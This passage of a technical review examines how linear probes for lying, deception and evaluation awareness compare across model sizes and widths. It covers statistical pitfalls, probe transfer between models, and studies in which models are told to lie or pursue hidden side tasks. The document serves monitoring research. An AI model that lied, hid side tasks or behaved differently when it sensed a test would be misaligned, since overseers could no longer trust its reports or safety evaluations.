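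Large, noisy entries are therefore the most likely explanation for Gemma-3-4B too, although these tests used other concepts. Outliers could also be the cause, because a few posts with extreme scores would lower d but barely affect AUROC. The AUROC of the difference-in-means scores would help distinguish the two explanations. A value near 0.80 on SH-Detection would suggest a poor direction, while a value near 0.97 would suggest outliers. Unequal variances in the two classes are a less likely cause, because the formula linking d to AUROC accounts for them if the scores are normally distributed.

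The choice of layer may also affect the comparison. The researchers measured d at the layer where logistic regression worked best, which isn't always where d is highest. In Llama 3.2-3B, d peaked at 2.20 at layer 14 but was 2.08 at the layer they used for SH-Detection.

### How width creates separation from noise

Suppose two classes don't differ, and each activation has p independent entries with a variance of 1. If we take n texts from each class, each class mean has a random error with a variance of 1/n in every entry. The difference between the two means therefore has a variance of 2/n per entry, and its squared length over all p entries is about 2p/n.

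Along this direction, the gap between the training classes is exactly the length of the difference. The scores within each class still have a standard deviation of about 1, so

d ≈ √(2p/n)

New texts have an average gap of zero, because the direction fits only the accidents of the training sample.

If the classes really do differ, with a true separation of δ along the ideal direction, the training d is about √(δ² + 2p/n). On new texts it is about δ² / √(δ² + 2p/n), because noise has tilted the direction away from the ideal one. With 100 texts per class, this gives:

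| Width | Training d, no real difference | Training d, true d of 2 | d on new texts, true d of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.81 |
| 2,560 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| 8,192 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 0.31 |

Two models can have the same true separation but different widths. If their probes are trained on the same number of texts, the wider model appears to separate the classes better on those texts and worse on new ones. Scoring the probes on held-out texts avoids the inflated training score but doesn't make the comparison fair, because the wider model's probe needs more training texts to find an equally accurate direction.

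Real activations vary much less evenly than this. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the same derivation holds with p replaced by an effective number of dimensions:

p_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

This equals p if all entries are independent and have the same variance. If one entry accounts for 90% of the variance, it is only about 1.2, regardless of the model's width.

The correction could be large for the self-harm results. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros do not describe using held-out posts to compute d, so noise may have inflated it. With 200 posts per class on X-Sensitive, noise alone would give a d of 3.2 in the narrowest model and 5.5 in the widest if every dimension had equal variance. The reported values are between 0.71 and 1.26, so the effective dimensions must be far fewer than the width. Even so, noise alone could produce Llama 3.2-1B's d of 1.26 with about 160 effective dimensions,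 and Gemma's 0.71 with about 50. Gemma's d may therefore be lower partly because noise inflated it less.

Henry (2026) described a similar effect of width on a different measure in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, which removed concept directions from the activations of 29 models and checked how much of the separation between classes disappeared. On average, removing the concept direction cut separation by 66.3%, while removing a random direction cut it by 0.07%. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio between these two figures, because a random direction overlaps less with the concept direction in a wider model. A higher ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents the concept more precisely.

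An earlier version of the paper reported the highest ratio, 863, for Gemma-2, and Henry interpreted this as a sign of more precise representation. After adding more concepts and models, Henry found that Gemma-2 had the lowest ratio of the four model groups and withdrew the claim. Comparison by rank is more reliable. The concept direction ranked above all ten random directions in each of the 472 combinations of concept and model that Henry tested.

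### Ways to make scores comparable

No single adjustment corrects for everything:

| Adjustment | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by within-class spread, as in Cohen's d | Overall scale | Noisy entries, outliers, inflation on training texts |
| Scaling each entry to the same variance | A few very large entries | Correlations between entries |
| Whitening | Unequal variances and correlations | Errors in estimating Σ, which tend to be worse in wider models |
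| Using ranks, as in AUROC | Stretched scores and outliers | A badly chosen direction, and little room for differences near 1 |
| Comparing layers at the same relative depth | Different numbers of layers | Concepts that take shape at different depths |
| Measuring the distance above a shuffled-label baseline | Separation from noise and from searching over layers | Confounders such as topic |

Whitening should have the same relative strength in every model. The average variance of an entry within a class was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. If λ were 1 in both, the Llama direction would be much closer to the difference in means, while the Gemma direction would be almost fully whitened. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set λ as a multiple of each model's average variance.

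They also compared all three models at about 44% of their depth, which was layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Averaged over three concepts, the AUROC at that depth was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. That depth would not suit every concept, since the probes in the self-harm study worked best in the last few layers.

Subtracting a shuffled-label baseline from the training d can still favour the narrower model. In the example with a true d of 2, the difference is 0.4 at a width of 1,024 but less than 0.2 at a width of 8,192. In this idealised case, the squared training d equals the squared true d plus the squared baseline, so subtracting the squared baseline and taking the square root recovers 2 at both widths. With real data, it is simpler to score held-out texts and shuffle the labels only to check whether the score could be due to chance.

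The separation score S from Henry's earlier work divides the distance between the class averages by the total spread. It has the opposite weakness, because the total spread grows with width, so the same true separation gives a lower score in a wider model. If every dimension has the same variance, a true d of 2 gives an S of 0.063 at a width of 1,024 and 0.022 at 8,192. On pure noise, S is about √(2/n) at any width, or 0.09 with 250 texts per class, so chance differences don't inflate it more in wider models.

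Applying one separation cut-off to many models is even riskier than comparing their scores. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that tries to detect whether someone has removed a model's safety training. It uses 16 pairs of prompts to calculate Cohen's d between harmful and harmless requests. A model passes if d is above 3.5 and is classed as having no safety training if d is below 2.0. Among seven ordinary instruction-tuned models from four families, d ranged from 1.39 to 8.37.

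Much of that range may be noise, because the scanner selects the layer, fits the direction and calculates d on the same 16 pairs. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had the highest score, resampling the pairs gave a 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below the reported 8.37. Messenger calculated 42 such intervals, for three concepts in 14 models, and 26 included the cut-off of 3.5. Messenger also left out each model in turn, reset the cut-offs on the other 13 and classified the one left out. Ten of the 14 classifications matched the models' labels, and the cut-off for passing varied between 2.97 and 4.55 depending on which model was left out.

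### Comparing spread as well as averages

Two classes can have the same average activation but differ in how their activations vary. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) measures differences in both average and variation in two language models with very different designs. GPT-OSS-20B reads text from left to right and has a width of 2,880. BERT-large, an older and much smaller model, reads the whole sentence at once and has a width of 1,024.

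The researchers used 100 sentences per class and averaged the final layer's activations over each sentence. Their distance ratio is the cosine distance between the classes divided by the average distance within them, so 1 means no separation. Their covariance difference is the size of the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices, divided by the matrices' average size. They reduced the activations to 50 principal components before calculating it, and compared the result with the values from 1,000 random relabellings of the sentences.

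| Classes | Model | Distance ratio | Covariance difference | p-value for covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.406 | 1.238 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.487 | 1.267 | < 0.001 |
| Information security and theory of computation | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.358 | 1.268 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.505 | 1.195 | < 0.001 |
| Hateful and other election tweets | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.025 |
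| | BERT-large | 1.012 | 0.492 | 0.130 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as the distinction between classes becomes less clear to people. Both models' results for the tweets fit this conclusion, but BERT's distance ratio was slightly higher for the two branches of computer science than for computer science and Shakespeare. Differences in style may also have helped to separate the academic classes, because the academic sentences came from several sources, while the tweets all came from one collection.

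The results for tweets show why each model needs its own baseline. BERT had a larger covariance difference than the other model (0.492 against 0.416), but random relabelling produced a difference at least as large more often for BERT. Comparing only the raw values would wrongly make the evidence of a difference look stronger for BERT.

A distance ratio near 1 also doesn't rule out a good probe. For example, if a model has a width of 2,880 and equal variances, and the classes differ along one direction with a true d of 2, the best linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.92. The ratio of ordinary distances would be only about 1.0003, because 2,879 irrelevant dimensions contribute to every distance. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of separation on their measures doesn't make classification impossible. Conversely, a covariance difference doesn't show that a linear probe will work.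 If two classes follow normal distributions with the same mean, no linear probe can rank one above the other, however different their covariances are.

### Carrying a direction to another model

Researchers can apply one model's probe to another model instead of comparing scores from two separate probes. This requires a map between the two activation spaces, because they usually have different widths and unrelated axes. Researchers usually build the map by running the same texts through both models and using linear regression to predict one model's activations from the other's. The texts need no labels for the behaviour.

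Suppose we have a probe w for model A and want to use it in model B. We translate B's activation x_B into A's space with a matrix M and an offset c, then apply the probe:

w · (M x_B + c) = (Mᵀw) · x_B + w · c

Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on B, with direction Mᵀw and a constant. Steering directions need a map the other way, from A to B, because they describe a change to A's activation that must be converted into a change to B's.

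Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between their three models on 12,800 texts from Wikipedia. They then moved probes for true answers and for positive reviews between every pair of models, in both directions. The moved probes' AUROC exceeded 0.5 by 81 to 91% as much as that of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the moved probe's would be 0.88 to 0.93.

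The loss is larger when measured by Cohen's d, where the moved probes kept only 65 to 79% of their original value. An operator using a moved probe could therefore miss many more cases. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 catches 63% of cases at an FPR of 1%, while the moved version would catch between 28 and 41%.

A probe can lose most of its ability to separate classes when it is moved to another model with the wrong map. When Sadeghi and Becker treated the probes like steering directions and mapped them forward into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of the amount by which their AUROC had exceeded 0.5, and one probe's AUROC fell below 0.5. The correct method kept at least 86% of that amount for the same pairs.

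Steering directions lost more than probes in most cases when moved between models. The moved difference-in-means directions had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance, and the 12 aren't independent, because they involve only three models. The maps explained only 13 to 47% of the variance on the test texts, compared with 48 to 70% on new Wikipedia text. A direction may therefore work badly after the move because the map is poor, rather than because the two models represent the concept differently.

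A simpler map that allows only rotations worked about as well for probes in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but kept only 57% and 76% when the researchers moved the sentiment probes into Gemma. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also uses rotations, fitted on one set of concepts and tested on others. It concludes that language and vision models approximately agree up to a rotation.

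Other studies have mostly moved directions between models of the same family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe moved from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as the larger model's own probe. The researchers also took directions that change the language of a reply in Gemma-2-2B and moved them to Gemma-2-9B. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) likewise uses small models to steer large ones.

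*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map without running any texts, using the vectors that turn each model's final activation into a next-token prediction. Steering directions transferred this way from Llama-3 models with one and three billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the eight-billion-parameter model. Moving directions between model families seems harder. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), directions translated from Gemma to Llama worked better than random ones in most layers but much worse than Llama's own.

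A probe moved to another model also needs a new threshold. The constant w · c shifts every score by the same amount, which is easy to correct, but errors in the map between the models can change the spread of scores on harmless inputs.

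## Does separation grow with model size?

In most studies of lying, truth and harmful requests, probes separate the two classes better in larger models. For evaluation awareness, however, two studies with nearly the same method found opposite trends, and a third found that separation can rise or fall with model size depending on how the prompts are worded.

### Two studies of evaluation awareness

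Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, safety tests become misleading, so it matters whether larger models notice more often. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that separation between tests and ordinary use rises predictably with size, based on 15 models from the Gemma-3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama-3.1 families with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

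Their directions come from 203 questions by Jord Nguyen and colleagues, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with answers that point to a test or to ordinary use. At each layer, the direction is the difference in means between the two kinds of answer. The researchers then scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them from tests and half from ordinary use, and calculated

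statistic = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts as much as one of 0.7. The statistic can't be negative, so even a meaningless direction gets a value above zero.

Chaudhary and colleagues describe the trend as a power law but give no correlation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reports a correlation of +0.60 between the statistic and model size. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis. In those models, the statistic did not rise with size and peaked at unusual layers. They suspected that the models had seen benchmark questions in training, but even if so, leaving them out removed counterexamples to the trend.

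Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same questions and test prompts on 11 models from three families, with more sizes per family:

| Family | Sizes | AUROC at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
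| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.873, 0.694 |

The AUROC falls as model size increases in Gemma and has no clear trend in Qwen. Across all 11 models, its correlation with the logarithm of size is −0.55. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts.

Models with good separation also couldn't always recognise a test when asked. Manek had each model classify the same prompts in words. The 1B Llama had the highest AUROC but was right on only 51% of the prompts for which it gave a usable answer, while the 2B Gemma was right on 77%.

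Manek's main claim is that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen, it was 97% of the way through the 3B model but only 2% of the way through the 14B model. Noël resampled the test prompts and found that the best layer typically moved across 26% of a model's layers, and in one case across 83%. Many layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the data determine which one scores highest. Noël concludes that this method can't show whether the best layer shifts with model size.

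### The same models with 36 prompt framings

Noël tested how the trend changes when only the prompts used to compute the direction vary. He wrote six prompt framings that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary deployment. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, using identical tasks, gave 36 directions for each model. He worked mainly with four Qwen2.5 models and scored every direction on the same 400 test prompts with the same statistic.

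Here are three of the 36 results. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which supervisors watch a monitored trial, and differ only in the deployment framing:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
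| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36, the correlation ran from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

A correlation over only four models can easily be extreme, and it doesn't measure how large a change is. The +0.94 corresponds to a rise of only 0.047 in AUROC, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Noise alone would produce a mix of positive and negative trends even if size had no effect, so Noël split the test prompts into random halves and calculated each framing's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, which implies about 0.87 for the full test set. The slopes therefore mostly reflect how these four models respond to each framing, and depend little on which test prompts he used.

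The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task gave nearly the same direction as the full set, so adding tasks could not have made the directions from different pairs match.

Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo-2. The correlations again ranged from negative to positive, from −0.62 to +0.999 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +0.995 in OLMo-2. But in every family, most framings gave an upward trend (58% in Qwen2.5, 67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2). A researcher who picked one framing at random would have found a downward trend 17 to 42% of the time, depending on the family.

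### Why more framings help and more test items don't

Suppose two models get these scores under two framings:

| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The overall average is 0.17. Model A averages 0.01 above it, and framing 1 averages 0.02 above it. If these two effects added up, model A would score 0.17 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.20 under framing 1. It scores 0.24, and the remaining 0.04 is the interaction, the part of the score specific to this combination of model and framing. In this table, the model effect is always 0.01 in size, the framing effect 0.02 and the interaction 0.04. Each accounts for a share of the variation in proportion to its square, which is 5% for the model, 19% for the framing and 76% for the interaction.

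More test items would make each of the four scores more precise, but framing 1 would still favour model A and framing 2 would still favour model B. Averaging over more framings cancels out these interactions, leaving the difference between the models.

Noël applies the same idea to the real scores, using a method from educational and psychological testing called generalizability theory. Test items are a further source of variance, because some items may suit some models better. The reliability of a comparison between models is then

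reliability = M / (M + F/k + T/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the interaction between models and framings, T is the variance from the interaction between models and test items, and R is the remaining variance. The study uses k framings and n blocks of test items. A reliability of 1 means that repeating the study with new framings and items would give the same comparison, and 0 means that the comparison is all noise. The average effect of a framing doesn't appear in the formula because it raises or lowers every model's score equally.

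Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores of the four Qwen2.5 models. F was 13.4 times as large as T. With one framing, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because adding items does not reduce F/k. That limit implies that F is about 47 times M. With unlimited framings and the original number of item blocks, the reliability would reach 0.541.

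Researchers often aim for a reliability of 0.80, which these four models can't reach through more framings alone. One reason is that their average scores over the 36 framings span only 0.023, compared with 0.102 for their published scores. If the true differences were as large as the published ones, about nine framings would be enough. For OLMo-2, the measured variances imply ten. These estimates treat each pair of framings as a single prompt. Allowing for separate effects of the evaluation and deployment framings raises the requirement to 56 evaluation framings.

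Details of the code also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in choices such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, far more than the choice of model did. At one point, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

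### Word counts and directions without content

The prompts used to test the probes also differ in format. Those labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words like "choice" and "would" indicated the first kind, and "write" and "message" the second. A direction that responds to multiple-choice format could therefore score well without detecting anything about evaluation. This doesn't prove that the published probes rely on format, because the classifier was trained on labelled prompts from the test set and the probes were not.

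To see how well a meaningless direction would score, Noël randomly swapped the answer labels in Manek's contrastive questions, so that the average difference had no consistent connection to evaluation. He kept everything else the same, including the search for the best layer. The resulting directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published statistics for four Qwen models, each tested with two prompt formats.

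For Qwen2.5-7B, the published statistic was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. Noël found that no model scored at least two standard deviations above the meaningless directions with both formats. One did with only the first, and two did with only the second. Manek's released code contains both formats but no record of which one produced the published scores.

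A random direction can do this well because the two kinds of prompt have very different activations overall. Along a random direction, the squared Cohen's d is on average about

d² ≈ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / tr Σ

This is the square of the separation score S from the third section. When the class averages are far apart relative to the total spread, the classes differ somewhat along most directions. Random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, ignoring their sign, and choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers raises that further.

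The same problem appears with refusal. Noël tested refusal directions on harmful and harmless requests, and word counts again separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.993. Across evaluation awareness and refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept scored two standard deviations above meaningless directions.

### What remains of the two trends

The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues found remained after Noël applied the one correction he could. Searching over layers inflates the statistic, and he estimated that this inflation accounts for 30% of the typical published value. It hardly depends on model size, so subtracting it lowered the correlation only from +0.60 to +0.56. He could not also test meaningless directions, because that would have required running all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

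Two of the published score files appear to have their rows and columns swapped relative to the others, which adds some doubt. Using the files as they are reproduces the published result, but swapping them back changes the sign of the trend. Noël takes no position on which version is right. He has contacted both groups of authors and reports no reply.

The framing experiment also weakens the case for excluding Qwen. Small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under 18 of the 36 framings. If exposure to benchmark questions caused this pattern, it should appear under every framing, so seeing it under one framing is poor evidence of contamination.

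Noël attributes the disagreement between the two studies to framing, but both apparently used the same 203 questions to compute their directions. Differences in the models or code are a more likely cause, because the two main analyses have no model in common, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing only the chat template substantially changed the result for GPT-OSS-20B. The framing experiment instead suggests that either trend might not hold under another reasonable set of prompts.

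The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from four models in one family. The model's share of the variance was about 3% in Qwen3 and 13% in OLMo-2, where the reliability with one framing reached 0.26. Noël designed the framings himself, so they may vary more or less than those other researchers would write. But in every family, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the differences between models.

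Natarajan and colleagues varied the prompt pair within one model at a time and found that prompts matter a lot for deception probes too.

### Lie detection improves with size

The evidence that separation grows with model size is more consistent for lying. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with two billion to a trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions after a prompt that encouraged either honesty or lying, with 64 prompts of each kind. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly after a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer was probably a lie rather than a mistake.

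The rank correlation between detector accuracy and a published index of model capability was between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector. It would be 1 if lies were always easier to detect in the more capable of two models, and 0 if there were no relation. The activation probes did much worse on models trained to lie, as described earlier.

Two of the four detectors, the language-model judge and the classifier based on yes/no questions, don't use activations. They also improved as the models became more capable, so clearer activations can't fully explain the improvement. More capable models may tell clearer lies, or follow the instruction to lie more consistently.

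In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a sharper contrast between small and large models. They asked six models based on Qwen 2.5 to argue for the right or the wrong answer to exam questions, then fitted logistic regression probes to the last token of each argument. The probes' accuracy was close to chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70 to 80% for ordinary models with seven billion or more. It exceeded 90% for a seven-billion-parameter model with additional reasoning training.

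The larger models also followed instructions more often. A language-model judge classified 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. If these are the shares of supposedly deceptive arguments that really were deceptive, and every honest label was right, a perfect detector would score 83% on the small model and 90% on the large one. The difference in following instructions would then directly explain about six points of the observed 20- to 30-point gap. Training on wrong labels can also make a probe worse, but Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions.

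A more serious problem is that a small model may be unable to identify the correct answer. The filters checked the questions and the arguments, but not whether each model could do this. If a model couldn't, its activations could not separate arguments it believed from arguments it didn't, no matter how well it followed instructions.

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested probes on nine models, the largest of which were Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3. The models acted as agents in simulated workplaces, in some runs with instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

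All four types of probe did far worse on the smallest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models than on the larger ones. On the larger models, the four types usually scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where probes that read many tokens and layers together reached 0.98, while an average of linear probes at single layers reached 0.89. So a linear probe may not be enough even on a large model.

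The wording of the follow-up question also mattered less in larger models. It changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with nine billion parameters or more. Noël's main results come from models with at most seven billion parameters, so framing might matter less in larger models too. However, he varied the prompts used to compute the direction, while the follow-up question is part of the text that a finished probe is run on.

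In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used hints to push models away from their original answers, keeping only questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts without the hint. Detection was still weakest in the two models with the fewest active parameters (those used for each token), so uncertainty about what the small models believed is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

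### Measuring the trend on identical texts

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that separation grows with size. Wu and Wei gave the same texts to 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks. The texts come in minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that determine the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and replacing "Army" with "Marine Corps" makes it false. Nobody instructs the models to lie, and the labels are the same for every model.

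Wu and Wei measure error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error followed

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For true and false statements in Qwen2.5, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Doubling the size of the model therefore multiplied the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. The error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, which means that AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.944.

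These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and token, but ordinary linear probes on the last token followed the same kind of curve. The error also fell with model size on the other five tasks, which covered sycophancy, harmful requests, policy violations, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in data. How quickly it fell depended on the model family. On true and false statements, doubling the size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral-3.

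The number of labels affects how large the difference between models looks. For the probe that reads every layer, Wu and Wei fitted

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels and B is a constant, 3,400 for this task in Qwen2.5. With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As D grows, the last factor shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N). With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.82 for the largest, a difference of 0.26. With a million labels, the difference is only 0.12. The formula is approximate, with a typical deviation of 0.03 from the measured errors and a maximum of 0.115.

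So larger models needed fewer labels, although the last section showed that a wider model needs more when the true separation is the same. In these experiments, the separation grew with size, evidently by enough to outweigh the effect of the extra width.

The curves are regular enough to be useful for prediction. When Wu and Wei fitted them to three or more of a family's smaller models, 72% of the predictions for the next size up were off by at most 0.02. A straight line through the two largest of those models was that accurate 54% of the time.

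Noël's criticisms apply only partly here. Minimal pairs make it much harder to separate the classes by format or vocabulary, and six tasks with the same trend are better evidence than one. But Wu and Wei train and test each probe on the same kind of text, so their results don't show that probes of larger models generalize better to other data.

### Which explanation is right?

Several explanations could account for the trend, and they predict different results:

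| Possible cause | The trend should disappear if researchers |
|---|---|
| Larger models obey instructions to lie more reliably | give every model the same finished texts |
| Labels are more accurate for larger models | use only facts that every model knows |
| Capability matters, not the number of parameters | compare models of different sizes but equal capability |
| Larger models represent the behaviour more clearly | do none of these, because it should persist in all three tests |

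Wu and Wei already ran the first of these tests, and the trend remained. Obedience may still add to the trend in studies where models write their own lies, but it can't be the only cause.

The second test is only partly done. On true and false statements, a small model may do badly because it lacks a fact, such as which military branch Bruce Darnell served in. Most of the other tasks depend less on obscure facts, and their errors also fell as models grew, so missing knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. Cooney and colleagues did limit the questions to facts each model had learned, but this gave each model a different set, probably with harder questions for larger models. Using only questions that all 31 models answered correctly would remove that difference.

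Capability and size are hard to separate because they usually rise together within a model family, but they can differ a lot between families. The capability index that Cooney and colleagues used ranks Llama 3.3 70B below Qwen 3.5 2B, a reasoning model with two billion parameters. A simple first check would be to calculate the rank correlation with parameter count for the same 31 models and compare it with the one for capability. *Caught in the Act* also suggests that size isn't the only factor, since additional reasoning training raised probe accuracy from about 80% to 90% in its seven-billion-parameter models. But each model wrote its own arguments, so some models' texts may have been easier to classify.

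The most informative experiment would combine these controls. Researchers would choose statements that every model demonstrably classifies correctly as true or false, present them to each model under at least ten framings, and train each probe on the same number of labels. They would then compare models of different sizes but similar capability, and separately compare checkpoints from one model's training run. The checkpoints have the same architecture and number of parameters, so better separation in later ones would have to come from training.

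*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks evaluation awareness through four training stages of Olmo3, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. In all six models in the study, linear probes separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Meaningless directions can score well, so comparisons between checkpoints need the same controls as comparisons between model sizes.
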